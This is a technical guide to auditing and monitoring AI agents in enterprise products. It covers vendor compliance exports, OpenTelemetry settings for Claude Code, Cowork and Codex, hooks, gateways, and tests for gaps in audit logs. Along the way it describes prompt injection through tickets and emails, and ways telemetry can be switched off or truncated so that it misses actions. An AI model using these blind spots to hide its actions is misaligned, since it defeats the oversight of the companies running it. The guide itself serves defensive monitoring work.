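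The June change does not cover Gemini in other programs, such as the "Help me write" feature in Gmail and Docs. Text that Gemini inserts into a document stays there, but the prompt that produced it may be gone. Vault's weaker coverage of these programs matters for detecting prompt injection, because an attacker's hidden instruction is more likely to reach Gemini through an email or a shared document than through a question typed into the Gemini app.

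Gemini Notebook, which answers questions about sources that a user supplies, has its own log. Google's *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console* (2026) announced it on 3 September. The log covers user identity, network address and the resources involved, and administrators have to turn on its export to BigQuery. Google is inconsistent about whether it keeps the text of prompts and responses. Its privacy documentation says they are not retained after the session ends, but the September announcement mentions stored chat histories. A company should check which is true for its own accounts before promising anyone that the text will or won't be available.

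#### Agents in Workspace Studio

Workspace Studio lets employees build automated flows without writing code, and some of these flows can now send emails or edit files on their own. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), from 17 August the ordinary Drive or Gmail audit event for these actions includes the flow's unique identifier and owner.

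This applies only to newly created flows, although Google plans to support existing ones later. Until then, an older flow may leave a Gmail event that looks as if the flow's owner sent the message. A team could ask owners to rebuild the few flows that send data outside the company, and keep a list of the rest.

### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code and also works as an agent, on both GitHub's servers and developers' computers. The ordinary GitHub audit log keeps records of changes to Copilot settings and licences, and of agent activity on the GitHub website, for 180 days. It omits client session data, such as the prompts a developer sends from her own machine.

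For activity on the website, the log records the action and the person who initiated it, and marks the actor as an agent. Events from an agent session also include an identifier for that session, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. An analyst can see that an agent opened a pull request (a proposal to change code) for a particular developer, but can't read the session's text in the log.

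GitHub began to offer this text on 2 July. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced access to prompts, responses and tool calls from cloud agents, the command line, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio and partner editors such as those from JetBrains. The preview was for companies with enterprise managed users, which are accounts that the company creates and controls, rather than developers' personal accounts. GitHub's documentation also lists companies that use its data residency service as eligible, and GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* still labels the feature a public preview.

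Companies outside those two groups have to collect local prompts themselves. GitHub says some use hooks to send events from the command-line program to their own logging service.

Each streamed record holds the body of one request or response, with a numeric user ID, a timestamp and other identifiers. GitHub trims any record over 1 MB and marks it as truncated. Long sessions are probably the most likely to exceed the limit, because agent programs commonly resend the earlier conversation with each request. An analyst should check for the truncation mark before concluding that a request or response did not contain some text.

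Joining these records to the audit log may also take work. The streamed record has no separate field for the agent session identifier, and it has a user number where the audit log has a user name. Unless the session identifier is in the record's body, a team may need to look up the user name for each number and match the records by time.

GitHub can send the session records to Purview as well as to a SIEM. Purview accepts only Copilot session events from GitHub, according to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, so a company that chooses Purview needs a second destination for the rest of its GitHub audit events.

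### The exports compared

In the table, "not given" means that the vendor's pages discussed above contain no figure.

| Record | Prompts and responses | Tool calls or agent actions | Plan | Delay | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform | Yes | Yes, for Codex and connected apps | ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Minutes | 30 days |
| Claude chats and sessions | Yes | Yes, at least web and MCP calls | Claude Enterprise | Not given | Not given |
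| Claude Platform activity feed | No | Administrative and resource events only | Claude Platform | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini log events | No | Name of the feature used | Varies by Workspace edition | A couple of minutes | 6 months |
| Gemini app conversations in Vault | Yes | Not given | Business Plus, Enterprise Standard or Plus, and others | Not given | Set by the administrator |
| Workspace Studio events | Not given | Yes, with flow details for new flows | Most Workspace business, enterprise and education editions | A couple of minutes | 6 months |
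| GitHub audit log | No | Agent activity on the GitHub website | Copilot Business or Enterprise | Not given | 180 days |
| Copilot session records (preview) | Yes | Yes | Managed users or data residency | Continuous stream | From the day streaming starts, or 48 hours through the API |

Google's records are the least helpful of the four when an analyst has to decide between two explanations of an agent's action. Google's broadest log has no text, and the tool that does hold text covers only part of Gemini. The other three vendors provide enough content to settle many cases, if the employee used a covered surface and someone had turned on the export.

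### What a late start loses

Suppose an attacker plants a hidden instruction on 3 August, an agent follows it and leaks data that day, and the company discovers the leak on 20 September. No administrator has set up exports.

If the agent was Codex, the session's records are gone, because OpenAI's logs now go back only to 21 August. If it was Copilot on a developer's laptop, GitHub's stream can't provide the records, because it covers activity only from the time an administrator enables it. The API for the same records goes back only 48 hours. GitHub's ordinary audit log still covers 3 August, but it never included local prompts.

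With Gemini, the log event remains and may show that the employee summarised an email. The conversation remains only if she used the Gemini app and the company's settings have preserved it. Setting up a Vault rule at this point helps preserve later conversations, but Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault* warns that a new rule can take up to 24 hours to take effect and that Vault does not retain messages users delete in the meantime.

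It is harder to predict how much past activity a company can export from Claude. In Anthropic's guide, two security suppliers, Forcepoint and Concentric AI, advertise that their integrations also collect historical activity. The API evidently returns some older records, but neither supplier states a limit or promises to include old Cowork sessions. A company that starts exporting late should request the oldest available records on the first day, before more of them expire.

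An export can also lose records after it has started on time. If a collector that uses GitHub's API fails at 6 p.m. on Friday and resumes at 9 a.m. on Monday, it cannot recover records from the first 15 hours of the outage. GitHub's audit stream allows longer interruptions because it buffers seven days of events during a pause. After a ten-day pause, a company loses the first three days of events, and after three weeks or more it loses everything from the pause. The receiving system may have a stricter limit. Datadog rejects logs more than 18 hours old, so a stream to Datadog can lose data after a pause of less than a day.

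### Listing every surface that staff use

A surface is a way of reaching a product, such as a website, a desktop app or a command line program. One product can have several surfaces, and coverage can differ considerably between them, so a list of product names is too coarse for planning. The following procedure produces a more useful list.

1. List every account the company has with each vendor, including ChatGPT workspaces, Claude organisations, GitHub enterprises and developer API accounts. Departments often hold their own, so check expense claims as well as central contracts.
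2. Under each product, write down every available surface: web, desktop, mobile, command line, editor extension, office add-in, hosted agent and third-party cloud.
3. Note how people log in on each surface. A company login, a personal account and an API key need separate lines.
4. Search for use that nobody reported. EDR records can reveal agent programs on laptops, build server settings can reveal API keys, and cloud bills can reveal models on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry.
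5. Compare the list with the vendors' usage figures. In July, GitHub (2026) added daily users, sessions and prompts for its Copilot app to its usage reports, while its announcement of session streaming does not name that app. OpenAI's dashboard counts daily Codex users separately for the command line, editor, cloud and code review. If the figures show 40 users on a surface and the export contains no records from it, the team has found a gap.
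6. Mark each surface as recorded with text, recorded as metadata or unrecorded, and add the date and the vendor page that supports the entry. Repeat this at least every few months, since coverage has changed that quickly in 2026.

For Claude Code, part of the finished list could look like this:

| Surface | Account | Transcript in the Compliance API |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | Claude Enterprise | Yes |
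| Desktop app | Claude Enterprise | Yes |
| Web | Claude Enterprise | No |
| Command line | Claude Platform | No |
| Command line | Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry | No |

The team can move some developers from the last two rows to a Claude Enterprise login. If others have to stay on a third-party cloud, it can collect records from their computers with hooks or OpenTelemetry. Neither would help much with Claude Code on the web, which runs on Anthropic's servers, so the company has to accept the gap in its records or restrict use of the web version.

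## Collecting telemetry from agents on employees' computers

When sessions don't reach a vendor's compliance export, the company can collect records on the employee's computer, because the agent program there handles every prompt and tool call. Claude Code, Cowork and Codex can report their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and sending telemetry. A collector, which is a program run by the company or a supplier it chooses, receives the data and passes it to a SIEM.

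### Metrics, events and traces

OpenTelemetry carries three kinds of signal:

- A metric is a number measured over time, such as how many sessions started or how much text the model processed.
- An event is a record of one thing that happened at one moment, such as a tool call.
- A trace shows how the steps of a job fit together. Each step is a span, with a start, an end and usually a parent span.

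Events are the most useful of these for security work. A metric may show that an engineer's agent processed ten times its usual amount of text on Tuesday, but an analyst has to search the session's events to find out why. Traces help when an agent starts a subagent, because they show the subagent's calls under the call that created it. Claude Code's traces are still in beta, and an administrator has to turn them on separately.

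### One prompt in Claude Code

Anthropic's telemetry reference for Claude Code is undated, but it describes features up to version 2.1.287. The table uses invented values to apply the reference to the case of the engineer who asked her agent to summarise a ticket. Bash is Claude Code's tool for running commands.

| Event | Recorded by default | Added by the content settings |
|---|---|---|
| user_prompt | 26 characters long | "Summarise ticket BUILD-412" |
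| api_request | Model, amount of text, cost, duration | Nothing of note |
| tool_decision | mcp_tool, accepted, source "config" | Names of the MCP server and tool |
| tool_result | mcp_tool, succeeded, 3,900 bytes returned | The same names, and the ticket number |
| api_request | As above | Nothing of note |
| tool_decision | Bash, accepted, source "user_temporary" | The full command |
| tool_result | Bash, succeeded, 210 bytes returned | The full command |
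| api_request | As above | Nothing of note |
| assistant_response | Length of the summary | The summary |

All nine events have the same prompt.id, an identifier that Claude Code attaches to everything it does between one prompt and the next. An analyst who starts from the Bash command can filter on that value to find the earlier request and ticket fetch. A second identifier, tool_use_id, pairs each decision with its result. If the engineer had refused the command, there would be a tool_decision event but no tool_result.

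If the agent had read the ticket under one prompt and opened the key under the next, the analyst using this filter would see only that it opened the key. She should search the whole session, using session.id, before deciding that nothing suspicious came first.

Claude Code logs a user_prompt event even on turns that it starts by itself, so the event doesn't prove that anyone typed something. The source "config" means that Claude Code decided without asking, but it doesn't identify the rule that applied. When an engineer chooses "don't ask again" at a prompt, Claude Code records that choice as "user_permanent". In ordinary interactive sessions, it records later calls under the same rule as "config", so an analyst could easily mistake the engineer's own rule for company policy.

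Any hidden instruction would be in the 3,900 bytes of text that the ticket service returned. The events record only the size of that text, even with logging of prompts and tool details switched on.

### Choosing what to capture

Claude Code sends no OpenTelemetry data until somebody configures it, and it then redacts most text. Five settings control the rest.

| Setting | What it adds | Signal |
|---|---|---|
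| OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS | Text of prompts, and of responses unless the next setting is off | Events and traces |
| OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES | Text of responses | Events |
| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS | Commands, file paths, MCP names and other arguments | Events and traces |
| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT | What tools return, such as the text of a ticket | Traces only |
| OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES | Whole requests to the model and its responses, with the conversation so far | Events, or files on the machine |

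Events with tool details are a sensible minimum. Without them, an analyst knows that the agent ran a command but not which one, and every user-configured MCP server appears under the same name, mcp_tool. To record the text of the ticket, a company needs either traces with tool content or the raw requests.

#### Locking the settings

Administrators can deploy managed settings to every machine. A configuration for events with tool details could look like this:

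```json
{
  "env": {
    "CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY": "1",
    "OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER": "otlp",
    "OTEL_METRICS_EXPORTER": "none",
    "OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS": "1",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL": "http/protobuf",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT": "https://collector.example.com"
  }
}
```

Administrators can easily leave OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER out of managed settings. If they set only the collector's address there, Claude Code ignores any other address a developer sets, but the developer can still turn the events off, and so can a settings file in a repository the developer downloads. An attacker could therefore publish a repository that turns the events off and then gives the agent a hidden instruction. Setting the exporter in managed settings prevents developers and repositories from turning the events off.

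The protection also depends on the version. Before 2.1.217, a developer could redirect one signal to a different collector even when managed settings specified the company's collector. Since 2.1.274, the managed_settings_resolved event has listed the sources of managed settings on each machine, which helps a team find computers that the rollout missed.

Telemetry can also cover Claude Code on the web, which the Compliance API leaves out. According to Anthropic's reference, sessions that run in its cloud can be configured through server-managed settings or a cloud environment's variables. The sessions also need network access to the collector.

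### Cowork's changed default

Administrators set the collector for Cowork in Anthropic's admin console, but a separate key on each device, otlpContentCapture, controls whether events include text. According to Anthropic's current monitoring page for Cowork, recent versions of the desktop app send only metadata if the key is unset.

Older pages give a different default. Niemi wrote in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that Cowork sends prompts and tool details by default. That is still true of some older versions of the app when staff sign in with Anthropic accounts. A company could therefore be collecting prompts and tool details from some laptops but not others, even with the same console setting.

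Setting the key to an empty list, `[]`, stops the app from sending text on every version that supports the key. An empty string doesn't work, because the app treats it as if the key were not set. To collect text, an administrator lists categories such as `userPrompts` and `toolDetails` in the key. Recent versions also send Claude's responses whenever they send prompts.

The key has no effect on Cowork tasks started on the web or in the mobile app, or on scheduled tasks in the cloud. These send only metadata, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Losing the text of scheduled tasks is unfortunate because nobody may be watching when they run. Enterprise customers can look for the missing text in the transcripts on Anthropic's servers.

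"Metadata only" telemetry can still contain sensitive information. Cowork always sends the paths of folders that users connect, and a folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" can itself be sensitive. For staff with Anthropic accounts, it also sends email addresses. Whatever the setting, it sends API error messages, which can repeat part of the failed request.

### Limits that Anthropic documents

An analyst who works with Claude Code's telemetry needs to know where it stops:

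- Claude Code shortens any tool argument over 512 characters in the tool_input field, and limits the whole field to about 4,000. It does not shorten Bash commands in the separate full_command field.
- Tool output in traces stops at 60 KB by default. Claude Code never records the output of some tools, and it also skips images, PDFs and calls that end in an error.
- Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking even from raw requests and responses.
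- The event.sequence counter starts again when the program restarts. Within one resumed session, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one.
- Programs that Claude Code starts do not inherit its exporter settings, so a script's own telemetry goes nowhere unless somebody configures it separately.

The first limit could hide the evidence in the engineer's case. If the agent had written a 2,000-character script to disk and then run it, the command would show the script's name, and the tool_input field would hold at most a quarter of its code, which might not include the line that uploads the key.

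The restarting counter can also mislead an analyst about the order of events. Niemi describes the counter, event.sequence, as rising steadily within each session and suggests using it to reconstruct that order. In its current pages, Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the counter only to order events with the same timestamp. In a session that the engineer resumed after lunch, sorting by the counter could put the theft before the ticket that caused it.

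### How Codex differs

Codex also sends no OpenTelemetry data by default. To turn this on, a user or administrator must add an [otel] block to the configuration. Prompts stay redacted unless log_user_prompt is set to true. A file inside a project can't change these settings, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, an undated page that covers version 0.134 and later.

Codex's main events resemble Claude Code's. codex.user_prompt gives the length of the prompt, and codex.tool_decision records whether the user or the configuration approved a call. codex.tool_result gives the call's duration and success, along with a snippet of the output, which Claude Code's events lack. The snippet might be long enough to reveal a hidden instruction near the top of a ticket, but OpenAI's pages don't give its length.

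Codex also records the sandbox and approval settings when a conversation starts. The sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, so an analyst can tell from the first event whether a command could have reached the internet. OpenAI's pages list a conversation identifier but no equivalent of prompt.id, so in a long conversation the analyst would have to use the times of events to work out which prompt led to which call.

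Codex events can fail to reach the collector in two ways. Codex sends events in batches and sends the last batch when it shuts down, so a crash could lose the final events of a session. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also warns that exports can't reach the collector if the command-line program runs with network access turned off. Local Codex runs that way by default, so a team should send a test prompt from a standard laptop before relying on the pipeline.

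OpenAI advises customers to leave prompts out of logs unless their policy explicitly permits storing them, but its own security team stores them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a configuration with prompt logging on, and described how an AI system compares each endpoint alert with the original request, the approvals and the tool results before people review its findings. This practice is consistent with the advice if OpenAI's internal policy permits it, but it suggests that a team investigating agents will want the prompts.

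### A shared vocabulary that is not finished

An analyst can't run the same query on telemetry from Claude Code and Codex, even though both use OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry standardises how the data is transmitted. A separate set of rules, the semantic conventions, is meant to standardise field names, but the conventions for generative AI are still incomplete.

A working group began developing the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions in April 2024 (Greptime, 2026). Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced a separate event for each message with three fields that hold the system's instructions, the input messages and the output messages. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions into a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they were still labelled "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

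OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI make recording the text of prompts and responses optional. An earlier version, *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, allows a product to capture inputs and outputs only if the application has enabled it, for reasons that include privacy and the size of the data. A product can therefore follow the conventions fully without exporting any prompts, so a buyer who reads "supports OpenTelemetry" in a brochure should still ask which text the product can send.

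Even a field with a familiar name can have a different meaning. The conventions count all the tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) that a request sends to the model, including those the provider has cached from earlier requests. Claude Code's input_tokens field leaves out tokens that are read from the cache or added to it. If a request has 2,000 uncached tokens, 50,000 from the cache and 3,000 being added to it, Claude Code reports 2,000, while the conventions call for 55,000. An alert for unusually large requests that was written for one definition would fail under the other.

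### Hooks, and what happens when one fails

A hook gives the company its own record, made by its own script. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a collector for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When the agent wants to run a command, the collector works like this:

1. Cursor pauses the command, starts Elastic's script and passes it a description of the action.
2. The script replies that Cursor may proceed.
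3. The script writes a line to a log file, with the user, the machine, the command and the session.
4. Other Elastic software, already on the machine, sends the line to the company's central store.

The script replies to Cursor before it writes to the log so that a logging fault can't delay the developer. If the disk is full when the script tries to write, the command still runs but isn't recorded. By default, Cursor also lets the action go ahead if the script crashes without replying. In both cases, the log looks the same as if the agent had done nothing.

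Cursor's failClosed setting blocks an action when a hook fails, but it would not be enough here because Elastic's script gives permission before it tries to write the record. A team that wants a record of every command has to make the script write it before replying. That is worth considering for agents with access to live systems, but on ordinary laptops a small bug could stop everyone's work, so Elastic's choice seems reasonable.

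Elastic also found two ways for a hook to fail without any error. Cursor splits a script's path at spaces, so a script in a folder called "Application Support" never runs. It also reads its hook configuration only at startup. Elastic's deployment tools reported success on every machine, but no records arrived because people had not yet restarted the editor.

Elastic learned from the collector that agents read files about four times as often as they ran commands. It also learned that staff were using more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. But Elastic chose not to log prompts, responses or file contents, so its records would show the engineer's agent opening the key but not the ticket text that led it to do so.

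Claude Code and Codex offer hooks too. In Claude Code, the hook receives the same tool_use_id that appears in the telemetry, so an analyst can match the two records of a call. If either record is missing, collection failed or someone may have tampered with it.

### Gateways and session files

Two other methods don't depend on the agent's own reports. The first is a gateway, a server that the company places between the agent program and the model's provider. The setting ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL can send Claude Code's requests to a gateway, and openai_base_url can do the same for Codex. Niemi uses "gateway" differently, to mean the collector that receives telemetry.

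Tool results go back to the model, so the hidden text in the ticket would pass through the gateway, and so would the model's request to run a script. The gateway can't show whether the engineer refused that request or what the script did on her machine. It also records nothing from agents that connect directly to the provider, so the company has to block direct connections for the records to be of much use.

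The second method is to read the session files that agents leave on disk. Claude Code keeps transcripts in a folder under the user's home directory and deletes them after 30 days by default. Codex can also save transcripts. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's transcript format changes between versions, which makes the files a poor basis for daily monitoring. They are most useful after an incident, because they may cover sessions from before anyone set up telemetry.

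| Method | Records best | Misses | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own telemetry | Prompts, approvals and tool calls, already linked | What a script does once it runs | Somebody turns it off or sets it up wrongly |
| Hooks | Each command or file access, with the option to block it | Steps for which the vendor offers no hook | The script doesn't run, or stops before writing |
| Gateway | Full text to and from the model, for every agent that uses it | Approvals, and effects on the machine | An agent connects by another route |
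| Session files | Past sessions, including those before monitoring began | Sessions that the agent has already deleted | A user edits the file, or the format changes |

Most companies should start with the agent's own telemetry, since the vendor supports it and the events already share identifiers. Hooks suit products with weak telemetry and companies that want to block certain actions. A gateway takes more work to run, but it is the best of the four for a company that needs full text and doesn't trust the settings on its laptops. A developer with administrator rights can tamper with any of them, for example by removing a hook or altering a file before anything leaves the machine.

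### Privacy, secrets and storage

Developers write candidly to coding agents, and a complete log of their prompts also shows how they work. Elastic avoided most of the potential dispute over privacy by not collecting prompts. It also published an internal page on what it collects and restricted access to the data to a small team. The company reports no objections to the plan, but this is its own account, and staff might have reacted differently if the plan had included their prompts.

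Logs can contain secrets even when they leave out prompts. A developer's agent may put a password in a command, and Claude Code exports the full command when tool details are on. Elastic's script also keeps a copy of each hook's original data so that it picks up new fields automatically. If a Cursor update added file contents to that data, Elastic would start collecting them without having decided to.

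Redaction at the collector helps, but its rules need updating. Since version 2.1.287, Claude Code has sent the text of each prompt in two fields, prompt and prompt_text. A rule from last year that deletes only prompt would now let the text of every prompt through in prompt_text.

#### An estimate of daily volume

Elastic logged about 13 million events from 1,100 machines in two months. That comes to roughly 275 per machine on each working day. Cursor's hooks record most tool calls at least twice, so the figure suggests about 120 calls. The estimate below applies that number to 1,000 machines running Claude Code, and the other assumptions are guesses that a company should replace with its own measurements:

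- Each tool call produces one api_request, one tool_decision and one tool_result.
- Each machine also produces 20 prompts and 60 text responses a day, which brings the total to 440 events.
- An event without content takes 1.5 KB. Tool arguments add 1 KB to each decision and result, and each prompt or response adds 1 KB.
- A tool returns 8 KB on average.
- A whole request to the model averages 300 KB, because it repeats the conversation so far.

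| What the company captures | Per day, 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| Events without content | 0.66 GB |
| Tool arguments | 0.24 GB |
| Prompts and responses | 0.08 GB |
| Tool output | 0.96 GB |
| Raw requests, saved in full | 36 GB |

The first four rows add up to 1.94 GB a day, or about 124 GB over the 64 or so working days in a 90-day retention period. Raw requests would need about 2.3 TB. The estimate leaves out trace and indexing overhead, and heavy use of agents could multiply every figure.

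Prompts and responses make up only about 4% of the 1.94 GB, so privacy is a better reason than storage to leave them out. Raw requests take up so much space because they repeat text, and the same ticket may appear in dozens of them. Claude Code can instead send them as events and cut each at 60 KB, which would limit the total to 7.2 GB a day. But it probably keeps the start of each request, so longer requests would lose the newest text, which is usually near the end.

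A reasonable compromise is to collect events with tool details from every machine and keep prompts in a separate store that only a few named analysts can open. Tool output is worth storing on machines where agents read text from outsiders, such as support tickets, because a hidden instruction would appear in that output. Saving raw requests from everyone is hard to justify, but a company could save them from one machine during an investigation, after checking that its policy allows this.

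## Testing whether the logs are complete

When an analyst searches for an event and finds nothing, either the event didn't happen or no record of it arrived. She can't tell which from ordinary activity, because she seldom knows from another source what people and agents did that day. A security team therefore has to perform some actions itself, in an account it controls, and check which of them appear in the log. This method works for a vendor's audit log, an export or telemetry from laptops.

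### Four reasons for a missing event

An action may be missing from the log because the vendor never designed the product to record it. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) describes a test of the events logged when Microsoft 365 administrators publish, deploy, update or remove agents. The tester found these events only for agents from Copilot Studio. This suggests that an administrator could remove another kind of agent without producing such an event, even when the log is working as intended.

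Logs may be incomplete because somebody switched logging off or never switched it on. According to Microsoft's page on auditing as of April 2026, auditing is off by default for small-business licences such as Business Premium and for some free trials of enterprise licences. Newer tools have more such settings. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes two that let Defender monitor coding agents on a laptop. With one, Defender reads data that the agent program provides, and with the other, it inspects network requests from agents that provide none. Microsoft's standard policy for managed devices turns on only the first, so an administrator who deploys that policy and changes nothing else will miss the agents that provide no data.

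A record may also be missing because it is delayed or because a fault lost it. All four causes look the same on the day of the search.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed to be logged | The vendor doesn't list the event, or excludes this case | Look for another record of the action, or accept the gap |
| Switched off | The event appears after a change of setting or licence | Turn it on, and check the setting regularly |
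| Delayed | The event appears in a later search | Allow for the delay in searches and alerts |
| Lost through a fault | The vendor lists the event and the settings are right, but it is still absent days later | Report it to the vendor, with times and identifiers |

A customer can only conclude that there is a fault by ruling out the other three causes, and the vendor may still disagree.

### A test procedure

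1. Set up a test account with the same licence and settings as the real ones. A free trial is a poor choice, since its log may be empty for a reason that doesn't apply to the rest of the company.
2. List the events that the vendor documents, and save a dated copy of the page. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft's page of May 2026 lists 21 events for building and changing agents, plus the CopilotInteraction event for using them. Add any action that the team cares about but can't find on the list.
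3. Perform each action separately, a few minutes apart, and write down the time, the account and the agent. For prompts, Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, recommends including a marker that nobody else would type. The marker will help only in the store that holds the text, so the analyst has to find the audit record by user and time.
4. Wait at least 24 hours. Look again after a week before deciding that an event is lost.
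5. Search by account and time, without filtering on the event's name. Compare the results with the list, and check that each record contains the details it should, such as the name of the file.
6. Repeat the search in the SIEM, because an event can reach the vendor's log and then fail to reach the company's copy.
7. Run the whole test again after product updates and after any change to licences or settings. Cloud vendors can change a product without telling customers, so a monthly run is sensible too.

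The 24 hours in step 4 are a convention, because Microsoft doesn't state a maximum delay. As of January 2026, Microsoft said that records from core services such as Exchange and SharePoint typically appear within 60 to 90 minutes and that other services may take longer, but it didn't commit to a specific time. Microsoft used to publish a table of delays, but removed it in April 2022, according to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*.

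While waiting, the team can check that auditing is on. Administrators read the setting with a command that exists in two of Microsoft's command-line tools, Exchange Online PowerShell and Security & Compliance PowerShell. Bertram warns that in Security & Compliance PowerShell, the command always returns "False", even when auditing is on.

Step 5 avoids filtering by event name because the logged name may differ from the documented one. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) reported changing an agent's authentication settings in a test account and finding an event for a changed icon. This is one user's report, which nobody from Microsoft confirmed. But a tester who searched only for the authentication event would have found nothing and wrongly concluded that the log had missed the change. The only reply advises teams to test each action and list the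 names that actually appear, which is good advice for anyone writing alerts.

An event's name in the documentation can differ from its name in the log. Microsoft's documentation lists BotAppInsightsUpdate, but Datadog's researchers searched for the event as BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate. A rule that requires an exact match with the shorter name could miss events logged under the longer one.

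### Datadog's test of Copilot Studio

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a test that followed most of these steps. Researchers at Datadog noticed that some changes to a Copilot Studio agent produced no events. They then created a new agent, changed its settings, published it and shared it. After 30 minutes the log contained two kinds of event, one for the agent's creation and one for a call to an interface. Nothing else had arrived after 24 hours.

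Four events from Microsoft's list were missing. They record when an agent is shared, when it is published, when its authentication changes and when its App Insights logging changes. App Insights is a Microsoft monitoring service that can receive records of an agent's conversations. An investigator would want all four events because they show who could use an agent and whether it was keeping its own records.

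| Event | September 2025 | 15 October 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent published | Missing | Logged | No fault reported |
| Agent shared | Missing | Logged | No fault reported |
| Authentication changed | Missing | Logged | Logged sometimes or not at all |
| App Insights logging changed | Missing | Logged | Logged sometimes or not at all |

Datadog confirmed that the gap existed from 29 August to 25 September 2025, although it may have begun earlier. Datadog reported it on 2 September to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles such reports. MSRC reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Ten days later, Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing in the logs.

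Datadog originally reported a fifth event. In November, MSRC replied that this event was logging as intended, and changed the documentation to match. A team that tests against the current page would no longer find a discrepancy, so the dated copy in step 2 is worth keeping.

On 13 November, less than a month after the successful retest, Datadog told MSRC that two of the four events were missing again. MSRC said in December that it was developing another fix, due by 15 January. On 16 January, Datadog found that one of the two events was appearing some of the time. On 2 March 2026, MSRC said that its engineers could not reproduce the behaviour.

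Both sides may be reporting accurately. An intermittent fault can affect a customer's account but not the engineers' own, or appear only with a particular combination of settings. The event may also have been logged under another name. The forum report about the icon dates from February, when Datadog was still reporting problems with the authentication event. But a wrong name would not explain the original gap, because at that time the log contained nothing else that matched the changes.

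As of 9 September 2026, Datadog had not updated its article to report a further fix, and Microsoft's May list includes both events without a warning. The article is slightly confusing on this point because the section with search terms for the two events describes both as logging correctly. A company that relies on either event should test it in its own account several times, on different days.

A team can compare an agent's current authentication and logging settings with a saved copy. A daily comparison would reveal most changes even if no log event arrived. It would not identify who made them, and it would miss a change that somebody reversed the same day.

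### The Copilot flaw of August 2025

For a time, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records left out some of the files that it had read for users. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found the flaw by accident on 4 July 2025, while producing audit records to test a feature that the company was building. He describes the case in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, and believes that other customers could have triggered the flaw by chance.

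Korman reported the flaw to MSRC at once. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had already changed, although MSRC's tracker still showed that MSRC was trying to reproduce the problem. MSRC scheduled the full fix for 17 August and allowed him to publish from 18 August. Shortly afterwards, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reported an independent test using the kind of request that had gone wrong, and this time the record included the files.

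Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found the problem a year earlier. He spoke about it publicly at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to *AI assistant*, an article on the German technology news site heise. Korman learned of this only after his own report, and says Microsoft had not acted on Bargury's report.

The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* gives 4 July 2025 as the date of the incident, but that is only the day Korman noticed the flaw. If Bargury described the same flaw, Copilot records may be incomplete from August 2024 or earlier until 17 August 2025. For anyone who still uses records from that period, a file's absence is weak evidence that Copilot didn't read it.

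#### No CVE and no notice to customers

Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of security flaws. MSRC said it issues CVEs when customers have to act to stay protected. Microsoft would apply this fix automatically, so it would not issue one.

Korman replied that this contradicted Microsoft's policy. Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. MSRC then told him for the first time that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", so the promise didn't apply. On 14 August, Microsoft said on a call that it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw either.

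Korman accepts that the decision was consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he objects to the policy. Under the CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quotes in its 2024 post, a supplier should disclose a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if it requires "action or risk assessment" by others. Korman argues that Microsoft should apply this test to each flaw instead of relying on a severity rating. He believes customers had a risk to assess because they use audit logs to investigate incidents, meet legal duties such as those in American health privacy law, and provide evidence in court.

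Korman has the better argument, at least about telling customers. An automatic fix usually ends a customer's exposure to a flaw, but repairing a log does not restore the events it failed to record. A company that closed an investigation in June 2025 because a file didn't appear in the log might need to reopen it, and can't know this unless somebody tells it. Microsoft could have sent customers a notice giving the affected dates without issuing a CVE.

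### What a hundred successful tests can support

If a team performs 100 actions and finds a record of every one, the log might still omit some events. A standard calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

Let *p* be the proportion of actions that the log omits. If each action is equally likely to be missing, independently of the others, the chance that the log records all *n* test actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* very close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

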